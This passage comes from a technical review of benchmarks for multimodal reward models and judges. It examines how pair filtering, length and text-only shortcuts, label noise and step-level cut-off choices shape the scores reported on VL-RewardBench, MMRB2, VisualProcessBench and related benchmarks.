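| GPT-5, thinking mode | 96.8% | 97.5% | 82.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 97.1% | 70.2% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 95.4% | 76.6% | 57.7% |
| R1-Reward | 79.8% | 79.0% | 63.1% | 51.2% |
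| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8% | 58.4% | 41.3% | 46.0% |

Strong judges find nearly all of the planted misreadings and logical errors, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 do only slightly better than chance on natural mistakes by a single author. Part of the difference arises because the planted errors are in answers to easy questions. Chen and colleagues also told the general-purpose judges to give a verdict without writing out their reasoning, which probably lowers their accuracy more on hard problems.

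The published examples suggest another reason. One question shows a family tree and asks how a disease is inherited. The correct solution identifies person 4 as an affected daughter, and the damaged version calls this person a son. But the edit changes nothing else, so a later step still rules out one type of inheritance because person 4 is female. A judge could spot the contradiction without seeing the family tree.

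In another example, the question asks for the name of a cell organelle. The original solution has about 70 words and the damaged one about 125, because the model added qualifications such as "under specific conditions" to almost every point. It also added the false claim that chloroplasts have three membranes. A judge could reject this answer for its length, its hedging or the false claim, and none of these involves the image. The instruction to change as little as possible evidently did not always work.

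### Length and fluency

Li, Wen and colleagues report that the chosen answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID pairs and 67.8% of pairs in RLHF-V, a dataset with human preference labels. A reward model could therefore be right on about two thirds of the RLHF-V pairs by always choosing the longer answer.

VL-RewardBench draws on both datasets. Li, Wei and colleagues show that the differences in length between chosen and rejected answers centre on zero across the benchmark, and conclude that length does not bias the labels. But if rejected answers tend to be longer in one source and shorter in another, the two biases cancel out overall, and a reward model that recognises the source could still use length to tell which answer was rejected.

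Fluent reasoning can mislead a judge too. Chen and colleagues took questions that none of their answer-writing models had solved, wrote a bare correct answer to each, and paired it with a long, well-structured wrong solution. The twenty judges chose the correct answer between 2% and 36% of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 23.3% and GPT-5 in thinking mode at 20.6%. These low scores may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than fluency bias. Several strong models had failed to solve the questions, so a judge may have made the same mistake and taken the wrong answer to be correct.

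*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates these explanations by also asking the judge the visual question directly. Some judges misread the image. In other cases, the judge answers the visual question correctly but still scores the answer that contradicts the image at least as highly as the correct one, a failure that better perception would not fix.

### Shortcuts in the text

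Li, Wen and colleagues tested how well a reward model performs on text alone. They trained separate scalar reward models, all based on InternVL2-8B, on pairs from VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, and tested each model on held-out pairs from all three datasets. They then repeated the tests without images.

| Held-out pairs from the training dataset | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
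| Images in training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No images at all | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Removing the images from the test lowered scores by 2.8 points on average, while a reward model that had never received an image lost only 1.2 points. Li, Wen and colleagues also balanced the test pairs so that the chosen answer was the longer one as often as the rejected answer was. The accuracy of the text-only models fell only slightly, so the text must contain cues besides length.

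These cues do not carry over to other datasets. Reward models given images averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID was perfect on its own dataset but scored as low as 47.8% elsewhere. To link the decline to shortcuts, Li, Wen and colleagues split the pairs from unfamiliar datasets by whether a text-only model ranked them correctly. The model with images was on average 39.5 points more accurate on the pairs that the text-only model ranked correctly. This is consistent with both models relying on the same cues, but some pairs may be hard for any model, which would also produce a gap.

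Their remedy is to train a text-only copy alongside the reward model and use it to weight the pairs. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the reward model's loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the text-only copy's loss, the pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L}+\mathcal{L}_t}.$$

If the reward model gives the chosen answer a 70% chance of winning, its loss is 0.36. If the text-only copy gives that answer a 90% chance, the pair is easy to judge from the text alone, and its weight is 0.23. If the copy gives it only 20%, the weight rises to 0.82. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the text alone does not settle. The copy is not needed after training, so it adds no compute to scoring.

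The weighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. It also led to better choices among 64 sampled answers, as graded by GPT-4o, in all nine combinations of training dataset and test. But accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2% on held-out pairs from the training dataset. A benchmark whose pairs contain the same shortcuts as the training data would rank the better reward model slightly lower.

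VL-RewardBench takes pairs from all three of these datasets, and other groups use them for training. Chen and colleagues trained judges on 142,000 public preference pairs, about a fifth of them from POVID and a related dataset, RLAIF-V, after removing any questions that also appear in the benchmarks. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on VL-RewardBench from 63.9% to 77.2%, while its score on Multimodal RewardBench (without the safety questions) went from 65.7% to 65.4%. The judge may have become better at detecting hallucinations, which is what most of VL-RewardBench tests. It may also have learned to recognize the style of rejected answers in those datasets, which the benchmark still shares with the training data after duplicate questions are removed.

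### Scoring the pairs without the image

The control for such leaks is to run the benchmark again with the images removed. If a pair can be settled only by looking, a reward model without the image should be right half the time. Ye and colleagues use a measure for question answering that corrects for guessing and also suits preference pairs:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c},$$

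where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, 0.5 for pairs. A value of 0 means that the score depends entirely on the image, and a value of 1 means that removing it makes no difference. For the reward models that Li, Wen and colleagues trained with images, the formula gives 0.88 on VLFeedback, 0.93 on RLHF-V and 0.98 on POVID.

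The source questions also differ in how much they depend on the image. Ye and colleagues tested a three-billion-parameter model on two collections that supply reasoning questions to reward benchmarks. Without images, the model kept 66% of its chance-corrected accuracy on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, but only 27% on BLINK. The MathVerse figure is probably lower for the more visual subsets that VL-RewardBench uses. Judging a pair of answers without the image is also different from answering the question without it, because the answers in the pair contain clues.

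Two studies publish the control for judges that grade one answer at a time. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) asked 26 judges to score answers from 1 to 10, then replaced the image with a black one and asked again. If the score falls from $y$ to $\hat y$, they record the drop as a share of the largest possible drop, $(y-\hat y)/(y-1)$, and count any rise as zero. A fall from 9 to 5 gives 0.5. The average was 0.91 for Gemini-3-Pro and 0.68 for Claude-Opus-4.5 in thinking mode, but 0.19 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.1 also averaged only 0.30 when Lee and colleagues swapped the image for an unrelated one, so it often gave high marks to answers about a different picture. This is stronger evidence that it neglects images, because a judge that ignores a missing image may still use one when it is there.

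In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), judges accept or reject a single answer. With a blank image, they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and test condition, so the image helped. Neither study measures how many preference pairs a judge would still rank correctly without the image, and a judge could give both answers lower marks but keep them in the same order.

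Anyone with access to a benchmark's pairs can run the control without images, but the result depends on the reward model. A judge that wasn't trained on POVID's style of noise may score 50% without images on pairs where a model trained on POVID scores 99%. A high score without images also doesn't prove that the pairs are useless, because a reward model should reject a solution that contradicts itself or contains an arithmetic error, whatever the image shows.

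### What each kind of pair tests

Natural mistakes are the closest to those a reward model has to score in use. A model that misreads a bar in a chart carries the wrong value through the rest of its solution, as the policy would. These pairs test whether a reward model can recognise a plausible wrong answer, but it can pass without reading the reasoning, by solving the problem and comparing final answers. VL-RewardBench also excludes pairs in which both answers are wrong. When a policy is trained on hard questions, all its sampled answers may be wrong, and a learned reward model will still rank them and push the policy towards the one it ranks highest.

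Injected noise tests whether a reward model detects claims that the image does not support. It is a weak test of whether the model detects omissions or mistakes in the reasoning between reading the image and answering. A minimal edit changes only one fact, so a failure shows what the reward model missed, such as a colour, a number or a position. But changing a word or two cannot reproduce a solution that uses the wrong method from the start.

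Planted errors test whether a judge reads the reasoning when it can't rely on the final answer. But they are often easy to spot, because the rest of the solution still follows the correct facts. By contrast, the policy in the first section that misread both bars and still answered 25 did not contradict itself, so a judge can find its mistake only by checking the chart.

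## How benchmarks are made hard, and what filtering does to the scores

Benchmark builders choose which candidate pairs to keep, and that choice can change a score by 30 points. Most pairs in public preference datasets are easy for a strong judge. When Li, Wei and colleagues drew pairs at random, with the same mix of tasks as VL-RewardBench, Gemini models ranked more than 95% of them correctly. On VL-RewardBench, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 57.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 67.2%, largely because a filter had removed the easy pairs.

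### Keeping what four small models get wrong

The filter covers the general and hallucination pairs. According to Li, Wei and colleagues, the starting pool held about 100,000 pairs from five public datasets. They cut it down in three steps:

1. Four models with about seven billion parameters each (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL) judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order. The majority of the three votes counted as the model's verdict.
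2. The researchers kept a pair only if all four verdicts contradicted the dataset's label. That left 3,785 pairs, about 4% of the pool.
3. Graduate students checked each remaining pair, at about 65 seconds per pair. They dropped pairs with a wrong label or two wrong answers, pairs that differed only in style, poor images, and questions that needed specialist knowledge. They kept 932.

The filter's design helps explain why human reviewers had to reject three quarters of the pairs that passed it. If a dataset labels the worse answer as the better one, four models that judge correctly will all disagree with the label, so the pair looks difficult. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the labels in the pool are wrong, and that all four models choose the truly better answer on 40% of pairs and the truly worse one on 2%. The filter then keeps 2.0% of the pool as mislabelled pairs (5% × 40%)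 and 1.9% as correctly labelled but difficult pairs (95% × 2%). The total is close to the 4% that actually passed, and about half of it is label errors.

Li, Wei and colleagues deliberately chose small models. They argue that pairs selected because the best current models fail on them would soon become easy and might reflect one model's quirks. A mistake that four models share is more likely to reflect a common weakness.

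### Why scores fall below 50%

Filtering out the pairs a judge gets right pushes its score below chance only if the judge repeats its mistakes. A judge that flips a coin on 1,000 pairs gets about 500 wrong, and if it flips again on those 500, it scores about 50%. A judge that always prefers the longer description makes the same choices each time. If the longer description is wrong in 100 of the 1,000 pairs, this judge scores 90% on the full set and 0% on the 100 pairs that the filter keeps.

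Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filter models, scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs, or 143 out of 749. Random guessing would give a score of about 46% to 54%, so chance can't explain this result. Position bias can't explain it either, because the researchers shuffled the answers in both the filter and the final test. Something in the content of these pairs led the model to choose the wrong answer both times.

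Models outside the filter make many of the same mistakes. Eleven of the sixteen judges in the original tests scored below 50% on hallucination pairs, including Phi-3.5-Vision at 22.4% and GPT-4o-mini at 34.5%, which supports the idea of a common weakness. However, the filter seems to lower scores more for models related to those used in it. Qwen2-VL-72B trailed Llama-3.2-90B by 24.5 points on hallucination pairs but by only 3.7 points on reasoning pairs, which were not filtered. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports hallucination scores of 21.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the successor to the filter model, and 43.9% for InternVL3-8B. Llama and InternVL may be better at detecting hallucinations, but errors shared within the Qwen family would produce the same pattern.

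Bayes' rule shows how this works. If $W$ means that a judge is wrong about a pair and $F$ that the pair passes the filter, then

$$\frac{P(W \mid F)}{P(W)} = \frac{P(F \mid W)}{P(F)}.$$

If a judge's mistakes are unrelated to those of the filter models, both ratios equal 1 and filtering doesn't change its score. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rate rose from under 5% on random pairs to 32% on the filtered ones. Leaving aside the effect of the human checks, a pair that Gemini got wrong was roughly six times as likely as an average pair to pass the filter. A filtered score depends on both how often a judge is wrong and how closely its mistakes resemble those of the four small filter models.

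### Whether judges are worse at seeing than at reasoning

Li, Wei and colleagues conclude that visual perception is the main bottleneck for judges. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the pairs in which an answer is wrong about whether an object is present, and Qwen2-VL-7B was wrong on 80.9% of the pairs with recognition errors. On reasoning pairs, the judges they analysed had an average error rate of 41.8%. But the perception pairs were included because four small models failed on them, and the reasoning pairs did not have to meet that condition, so the gap in error rates could come from how the pairs were selected as well as from the type of task.

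Selection also undermines the finding that larger models improve more on perception. Moving from Qwen2-VL-7B to Qwen2-VL-72B cut the error rate on counting pairs from 74.1% to 55.9%, but random guessing would have cut it further, to 50%.

The random-pair control, however, suggests that the filter produced much of the apparent weakness in perception. Even if every mistake in the control fell on hallucination pairs, which make up 60% of the mix, the Gemini models would still have been right on about 92% of them. On the unfiltered reasoning pairs, they scored 58.4% and 64.2%. This doesn't prove that Gemini is better at perception than at reasoning, because some random hallucination pairs may contain the textual giveaways described in the previous section.

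Yasunaga and colleagues found that judges struggled with reasoning and safety on Multimodal RewardBench, which did not use small models' failures to select its pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored 86% to 87% on short visual questions and 68% to 69% on mathematics. But the visual questions may just be easy. Li, Fan and colleagues tested an untrained Qwen3-VL-4B that ranks two answers by the probability it assigns to each, without judging instructions. It scored 89.2% on the visual questions, above all three commercial models, and 58.2% on mathematics.

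A fairer comparison uses similar questions for both kinds of error and creates the errors in the same way. The planted errors in M-JudgeBench nearly meet these conditions. The seven judges in the previous section's table averaged 87% on the visual misreadings and 89% on the logical errors. The gap is small, although a judge can catch many of the misreadings without looking at the image.

Another test of the claim is to change how a model judges without changing its vision. *MSRL* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3-VL-8B as an ordinary judge. Li, Fan and colleagues left the same model unchanged and added their linear head, trained on altered captions.

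| Qwen3-VL-8B | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 52.0% | 64.2% |
| Frozen, with a trained linear head | 76.5% | 63.1% |

The head added 24.5 points on hallucination although the network processed the images as before, so the activations must already have contained information the judge did not use in its verdicts. Some of that information may concern the text, because altered captions can read oddly, so the gain doesn't measure vision alone. Chen, Huang and colleagues saw a larger change when they built a scalar reward model, VL-MDR, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They froze the image encoder and trained the language model and scoring heads. The hallucination score rose from 21.8% to 75.2%, and the reasoning score from 54.6% to 69.1%. Their training data came partly from four of the five datasets behind VL-RewardBench's filtered pairs, which could explain some of the improvement.

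Together, these results give little support to the claim that judges are worse at perception than at reasoning. Many of the low hallucination scores seem to come from how small models choose between two descriptions. Training can change this habit without improving their vision.

### Removing the pairs that judges agree on

For MMRB2, Hu and colleagues also used models to find difficult pairs, but they filtered before they had any labels. Nine judges, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5, compared the two answers in both orders, which gave 18 verdicts per pair. The researchers discarded a pair as easy if at least 90% of the verdicts (17 or 18) agreed. Professional annotators then judged the remaining pairs.

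| | VL-RewardBench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks filtered | General and hallucination | Text-to-image, image editing, mixed text-and-image generation |
| Filter models | Four, about 7B parameters each | Nine, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5 |
| A pair stays if | All four models contradict its label | At most 16 of 18 verdicts agree |
| Pairs that every filter model gets wrong | Kept | Discarded |
| Human role | Check existing labels | Give new labels |
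| Score of a small filter model | Qwen2-VL-7B: 19.1% on hallucination | Gemma 3 4B: 51% to 52% on the filtered tasks |

After filtering, VL-RewardBench consists largely of pairs that multiple models misjudge, so small judges score far below 50% on it. MMRB2 filters out such pairs along with the easy ones, and weak judges score near 50% on it.

A small calculation shows what removing agreement does. Suppose the judges agree on a fraction $u$ of the pairs and the consensus is right on a fraction $c$ of those. A judge that joins the consensus and has accuracy $a$ before filtering then scores

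$$a' = \frac{a - uc}{1-u}.$$

With $u = 0.4$ and $c = 0.98$, filtering lowers one judge's score from 80% to 68% and another's from 70% to 51%. The gap between them widens from 10 points to 17, although neither judge has changed.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can introduce bias, but argue that the variety of judges and the 90% threshold ensure that it removes only nearly trivial pairs. However, filtering by agreement also removes pairs that all nine judges get wrong, which would reveal blind spots common to most available reward models. People could label a sample of the discarded pairs to find out how many were of this kind.

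The human stage pushes scores up, because the researchers also dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed or were undecided. The remaining pairs are clear to people but not to models, so a low score is easier to interpret as a failure of the judge.

Hu and colleagues describe the nine-judge filter only for the generation tasks, not for the reasoning pairs. Nearly every judge except Gemini 3 Pro still scored lowest on reasoning. So in MMRB2 the unfiltered category is the hardest, the opposite of VL-RewardBench. These scores don't show whether perception or reasoning makes the pairs hard, because most of them are visual puzzles that need both.

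### The ceiling set by disagreement between annotators

A reward model cannot reliably score 100% if some of the labels are wrong. In VL-RewardBench, the reviewers' average kappa of 0.70 covers a range from 0.56 to 0.90, depending on which two reviewers are compared. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.70 means two reviewers agreed on 85% of the pairs. Suppose each reviewer is wrong independently at a rate $e$. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so $2e(1-e) = 0.15$ and $e$ is about 8%. A perfect judge would then score about 92% against one reviewer's labels and 98% against the majority of three.

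The real ceiling could be higher or lower. Reviewers who mostly confirm existing labels agree more often by chance, so the same kappa would correspond to fewer disagreements. The reviewers' discussion and the final check by two more people should also have removed some mistakes. But when reviewers misread an image in the same way, their agreement raises kappa even though they are wrong.

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, a judge with true accuracy $a$ scores

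$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon.$$

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the measured gap between two judges' scores is the true gap multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 8% wrong labels, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.4. The highest totals reported for VL-RewardBench, at about 82%, are still well below the 92% that a perfect judge would score with that many wrong labels, so label errors probably aren't the main limit yet.

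Under the same assumptions, the 95.6% agreement between annotators on MMRB2's generation tasks implies that each annotator errs about 2% of the time, but this applies only to the pairs left after filtering. A reward model in use also has to score answers on which people disagree, and for those no label is simply correct.

### How quickly the difficulty wears off

In 2024, the best macro accuracies on VL-RewardBench were 62.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 62.4% for GPT-4o. In 2026, a reward model built by Yang and colleagues reached 82.2% with only four billion parameters. Models not specially trained as judges have improved too. Molmo2-8B scored 68.4% in Yang and colleagues' tests, up from 39.7% for Molmo-7B in 2024.

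| Reward model | Reported in | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B as a judge | 2026 | 39.0% | 52.0% | 64.2% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with a linear head | 2026 | 47.5% | 81.0% | 66.3% | 64.9% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 2026 | 77.4% | 72.5% | 65.6% | 71.8% |
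| VL-MDR | 2026 | 71.3% | 75.2% | 69.1% | 71.8% |

The trained reward models in the table improved mainly on the filtered categories. The best general score rose by more than 26 points, but none of these models reached GPT-4o's 2024 score on reasoning. One possible reason is that preference training corrects the mistakes that the filter collected. Another is that training sets and the benchmark share source datasets for the general and hallucination pairs. GPT-5's 87.7% on the mathematical pairs suggests that larger models have also improved on reasoning.

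Some reported scores need checking before they count as progress. *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports that its reward model, Proxy-GRM, scores 93.1% on hallucination but only 75.2% overall. In the same comparison, R1-Reward scores 85.7% on hallucination and 71.9% overall. Combining that 85.7% with the general and reasoning scores in *MSRL*, however, should give about 77% overall. The papers may have sorted the pairs into categories differently. *Rationale Matters* and *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) count 1,247 pairs in the benchmark, three fewer than the original, which is too small a difference to explain the mismatch.

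On MMRB2, by contrast, the average score on the three filtered generation tasks rose by about 3 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro (72.3% to 75.2%), while the score on the unfiltered reasoning pairs rose by 13 (66.6% to 79.5%). The filter may have kept the generation tasks difficult for longer because it used some of the strongest judges available. But models may also improve more slowly at judging what makes a good picture than at solving puzzles with known answers.

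### What a lead on filtered pairs is worth

Filtering helps a benchmark separate strong judges. Both Gemini 1.5 models scored above 95% on random pairs, so the gap between them was less than 5 points. On the filtered hallucination pairs, the gap was 12.9 points. Pairs that both models get right cost money to check but don't show which model is better.

The larger gap says little about the size of the difference in ordinary use. If a fraction $f$ of a pool passes the filter, a judge's accuracy on the whole pool is

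$$a_{\text{pool}} = f\,a_{\text{filtered}} + (1-f)\,a_{\text{rest}}.$$

About 4% of the pool behind VL-RewardBench passed the filter. A judge that leads another by 12.9 points on that 4% gains only 0.5 points on the whole pool, and it would lose this advantage if it were slightly worse than the other judge on the remaining 96%. The pairs that passed matter more if a policy keeps producing the kind of answers that the four small models misjudged, but the selection doesn't ensure that it will.

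Random pairs from public datasets are a poor substitute, because they often compare answers from different models, whereas a policy's samples all come from one model. Hu and colleagues and the M-JudgeBench paper both report that same-model pairs are harder to judge. On the three generation tasks of MMRB2, the leading judges scored about 5 to 13 points lower when both answers came from the same model. On reasoning, the difference was small, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on same-model pairs.

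A reward model can also be better at judging a policy's own answers but score lower on a filtered benchmark. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a head to separate a policy's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The captions it chose had fewer invented objects than those chosen by two heads trained on edited captions. However, it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, while the other two scored 66.9% and 68.2%.

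## Benchmarks that grade each reasoning step

Testing a process reward model requires a label on every step of a solution. Such labels also expose mistakes that a right final answer hides. Suppose a right triangle has a hypotenuse of 20 and a marked angle of 60°, and the leg next to that angle carries the letter y. The question asks for y, and a policy writes five steps:

| Step | Label | Reason |
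|---|---|---|
| 1. The hypotenuse is 20. | Correct | Agrees with the figure |
| 2. Now we look for y. | Neutral | Makes no claim |
| 3. Side y is opposite the 60° angle. | Incorrect | It is next to the angle |
| 4. So y = 20 cos 60°. | Depends on the rule | True of the figure, but an opposite side would need the sine |
| 5. 20 × 0.5 = 10, so y = 10. | Correct | Arithmetic and answer are right |

The policy's two mistakes cancel out. If the policy had followed its own misreading, it would have used the sine and answered 17.3. An annotator who checks step 4 against the figure will mark it correct, but one who requires it to follow from step 3 will mark it wrong.

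### VisualProcessBench

VisualProcessBench, the best-known set of step labels for image questions, appeared together with VisualPRM, and the conference paper *VisualPRM400K* (2026) covers both. Human annotators labelled all 26,950 steps in the benchmark's 2,866 solutions. The questions come from MMMU, which contains college-level problems, and from four visual mathematics datasets (MathVision, MathVerse, DynaMath and WeMath).

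VisualPRM's training labels instead estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from each step. Its developers had a model continue the solution from that step several times and counted the correct answers. A wrong step can therefore still get a high estimate. *RelPRM* (Gui, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an arrow that runs from A to B. A step may wrongly give its direction as B to A, but the rest of the solution can reach the right answer without using that error.

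The count also depends on which model writes the continuations. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a process reward model on such counts and then had a weaker model finish the solutions. The reward model overestimated the weaker model's chances of success, especially on MathVision, which the reward model's training data did not cover. A process reward model can therefore fit its training labels well and still disagree with the human annotators.

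### F1 and macro-F1

To compare a model's scores with the labels, evaluators pass every step above a cut-off and fail the rest. For one class of steps, let TP be the number that the model rightly puts in the class, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it misses. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{correct}} + F_1^{\text{incorrect}}}{2}.$$

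Macro-F1 gives the correct and incorrect classes equal weight, which matters when most steps are correct. The table compares two invented models on 100 steps, 30 of them incorrect.

| | Accuracy | F1, correct steps | F1, incorrect steps | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every step | 70% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Catches 18 errors, wrongly fails 12 correct steps | 76% | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

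Evaluators leave out the 2,674 neutral steps when scoring, which leaves 24,276. The test allows only two verdicts, correct and incorrect, and neither fits a neutral step. Counting neutral steps as correct would favour lenient models, and counting them as incorrect would favour strict ones. Gui and colleagues still keep the text of neutral steps in the model's input because later steps may refer to it.

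Steps from the same solution are not independent, because a misreading in one often affects the next. A score near 62% would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points if all the steps were independent, and about 1.8 points if each solution counted as a single observation.

### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose a model gives four correct steps scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.70, and two incorrect steps scores of 0.80 and 0.60. With a cut-off of 0.5, all six steps pass and macro-F1 is 0.40. With a cut-off of 0.85, the same scores give a macro-F1 of 0.83, because both incorrect steps fail along with only one correct step.

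*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries a range of cut-offs for each model and keeps the one with the highest "overall validation F1", which it calls the benchmark's own protocol. It describes no separate validation set, so the cut-off is apparently chosen using the same labels that are used to compute the score. Tuning a single number on more than 24,000 steps leaves little room for fitting noise. But tuning hides whether a model's scores are systematically too high or too low, and a developer with new questions and no step labels cannot repeat it. Tuning also favours models that give numerical scores over judges that write only "correct" or "incorrect".

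Other papers use a fixed cut-off. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) passes a step if the model gives "+" a higher probability than "−". *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a cut-off of 0.5 for its model, EVPV-PRM, and Gui and colleagues use 0.8.

| Model | Macro-F1 on VisualProcessBench | Rule for passing a step |
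|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a judge | 51.0 | Verdict |
| Qwen3-VL-235B as a judge | 58.5 | Verdict |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | Verdict |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | Verdict |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | 58.6 | "+" more probable than "−" |
| VisualPRM-8B | 62.0 | Probably a tuned cut-off |
| RelPRM-8B | 66.2 | Above 0.8 |
| EVPV-PRM | 67.5 | Above 0.5 |

*RelPRM* and *Grounding the Score* report the same scores for VisualPRM on all five source datasets, although they use different cut-offs, so the scores in at least one of them probably come from earlier work. If those scores came from a tuned cut-off, the two newer models beat VisualPRM without one, provided nobody chose the 0.8 cut-off by looking at the benchmark.

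*VRPRM* (2025) reports the highest score among these papers, 69.2, with a model that writes out its reasoning about the steps. The model was trained on about 45,000 examples, compared with 400,000 for VisualPRM.

### VLRMBench

VisualProcessBench shows whether a model misses errors but not which kinds. Ruan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VLRMBench*, separate the kinds by planting them. They first assembled 1,000 correct solutions:

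1. They collected 16,550 questions from eight datasets on mathematics, hallucination and multiple images. Qwen2-VL-7B tried each question without the image and then with it, and they kept the 6,715 that it got wrong both times.
2. A larger model, QVQ-72B-preview, solved these questions. The researchers dropped its wrong answers, and GPT-4o divided the rest into steps, which left 3,335 solutions.
3. They removed very short and very long solutions and balanced the three subject areas. Three PhD volunteers checked the remaining solutions and corrected mistakes.

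From these solutions they built 12 tasks with 12,634 questions.

| Group | Tasks | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Mark the steps that contain an error, redundant text, an error in confident wording, an invented or overlooked object, a wrong attribute, a wrong number or symbol, a wrong spatial relation, or a mix-up between images | 62.4% average F1 over eight tasks |
| Outcome | Compare a solution with an altered version; predict from the first steps whether the answer will be right | 66.3% average accuracy |
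| Criticism | Explain an error; correct it | Behind Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had an average win rate of 53.3% |

Ruan and colleagues tested 21 open models with 2 to 90 billion parameters and five closed models, all from 2025 or earlier, and report that the performance gap between the two groups is narrowing. GPT-4o predicted the outcome correctly in 76.0% of cases. Its average across this task and the task of comparing two solutions was 66.3%, which implies about 57% on the comparisons, not far above guessing. Some of the altered solutions in the comparison task contain repetition but no errors, which may explain part of the low score.

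Planting errors gives exact labels, because the builders know which steps they changed. But, as with the planted errors in M-JudgeBench, the unchanged steps may contradict the altered one and reveal the error. The builders also used GPT-4o to plant errors and then tested it on the benchmark, so it may have recognised errors typical of its own output.

### ViLBench and the questions that need step scores

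*VILBENCH* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests step scores without step labels, by measuring how often the scores select a correct answer in Best-of-N.

To find questions on which step scores matter, they drew on five existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o write the solutions. Six open models then gave each step a mark from 1 to 5. The researchers ranked the solutions once by the marks for all steps and once by the mark for the last step alone. For each question, they calculated

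$$S = S_{\text{prm}} - S_{\text{orm}},$$

where $S_{\text{prm}}$ is the average performance with all marks and $S_{\text{orm}}$ the average with only the last. They used the ranking by $S$ to assemble 600 questions.

Selecting questions by a noisy difference exaggerates that difference, because some questions rank high by luck. The results fit that explanation. When GPT-4o wrote the solutions, as it had during selection, using all the marks raised accuracy from 28.1% to 31.1%. With solutions from three other models, the gains were 0.3, 0.9 and 0.0 percentage points. Before selection, using the last mark alone had worked slightly better than using all the marks on four of the five source benchmarks.

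Tu and colleagues also compared how well seven models answer questions with how well they choose among GPT-4o's solutions. The correlation was close to zero when the choice used all steps. GPT-4o was the best at answering but did poorly as a reward model, perhaps because it marks too generously. With only seven models, though, a true correlation of 0.7 could look like zero by chance. Results on VisualProcessBench are mixed. Qwen3-VL-235B scores only 0.3 points more than the 30-billion-parameter version, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B beats the 7-billion version by 6 points. A stronger model may judge steps better, but developers have to test whether it does.

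The advantage also depended on the type of question. Choosing by step scores raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.9% to 62.0% on MathVerse problems that rely mainly on text, but lowered it from 51.0% to 48.9% on problems that rely mainly on the diagram.

### Visual errors and calculation errors

Gui and colleagues more directly tested the difference between reading a diagram and calculating. For each of 100 questions from VisualProcessBench, they wrote one step about a visual relation and one calculation step, and made a wrong version of each. This gives 400 inputs, or 100 pairs of each kind. The relation edit changes one phrase and no numbers, while the calculation edit changes only the result. Each input includes the preceding steps but none of the later ones, and a tie between the correct and wrong versions counts as a failure.

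| | Calculation pairs ranked correctly | Visual-relation pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM | 95 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| RelPRM | 97 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

One question uses a triangle like the one at the start of this section. Changing the value of 20 cos 60° from 10 to 11 lowered VisualPRM's score from 0.818 to 0.037. Calling side y opposite the marked angle, when it is adjacent, raised the score from 0.924 to 0.963.

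The 31-point gap is far too large to be sampling error. On M-JudgeBench, by contrast, seven judges found planted misreadings nearly as often as logical errors. Those judges saw complete solutions, in which later steps could contradict the misreading. VisualPRM sees no later steps, so it has to check the image to catch a misreading, but it needs only arithmetic to catch an error such as "20 cos 60° = 11". VisualPRM is therefore worse at checking visual relations than at checking arithmetic, but this does not mean it is worse at perception than at reasoning in general.

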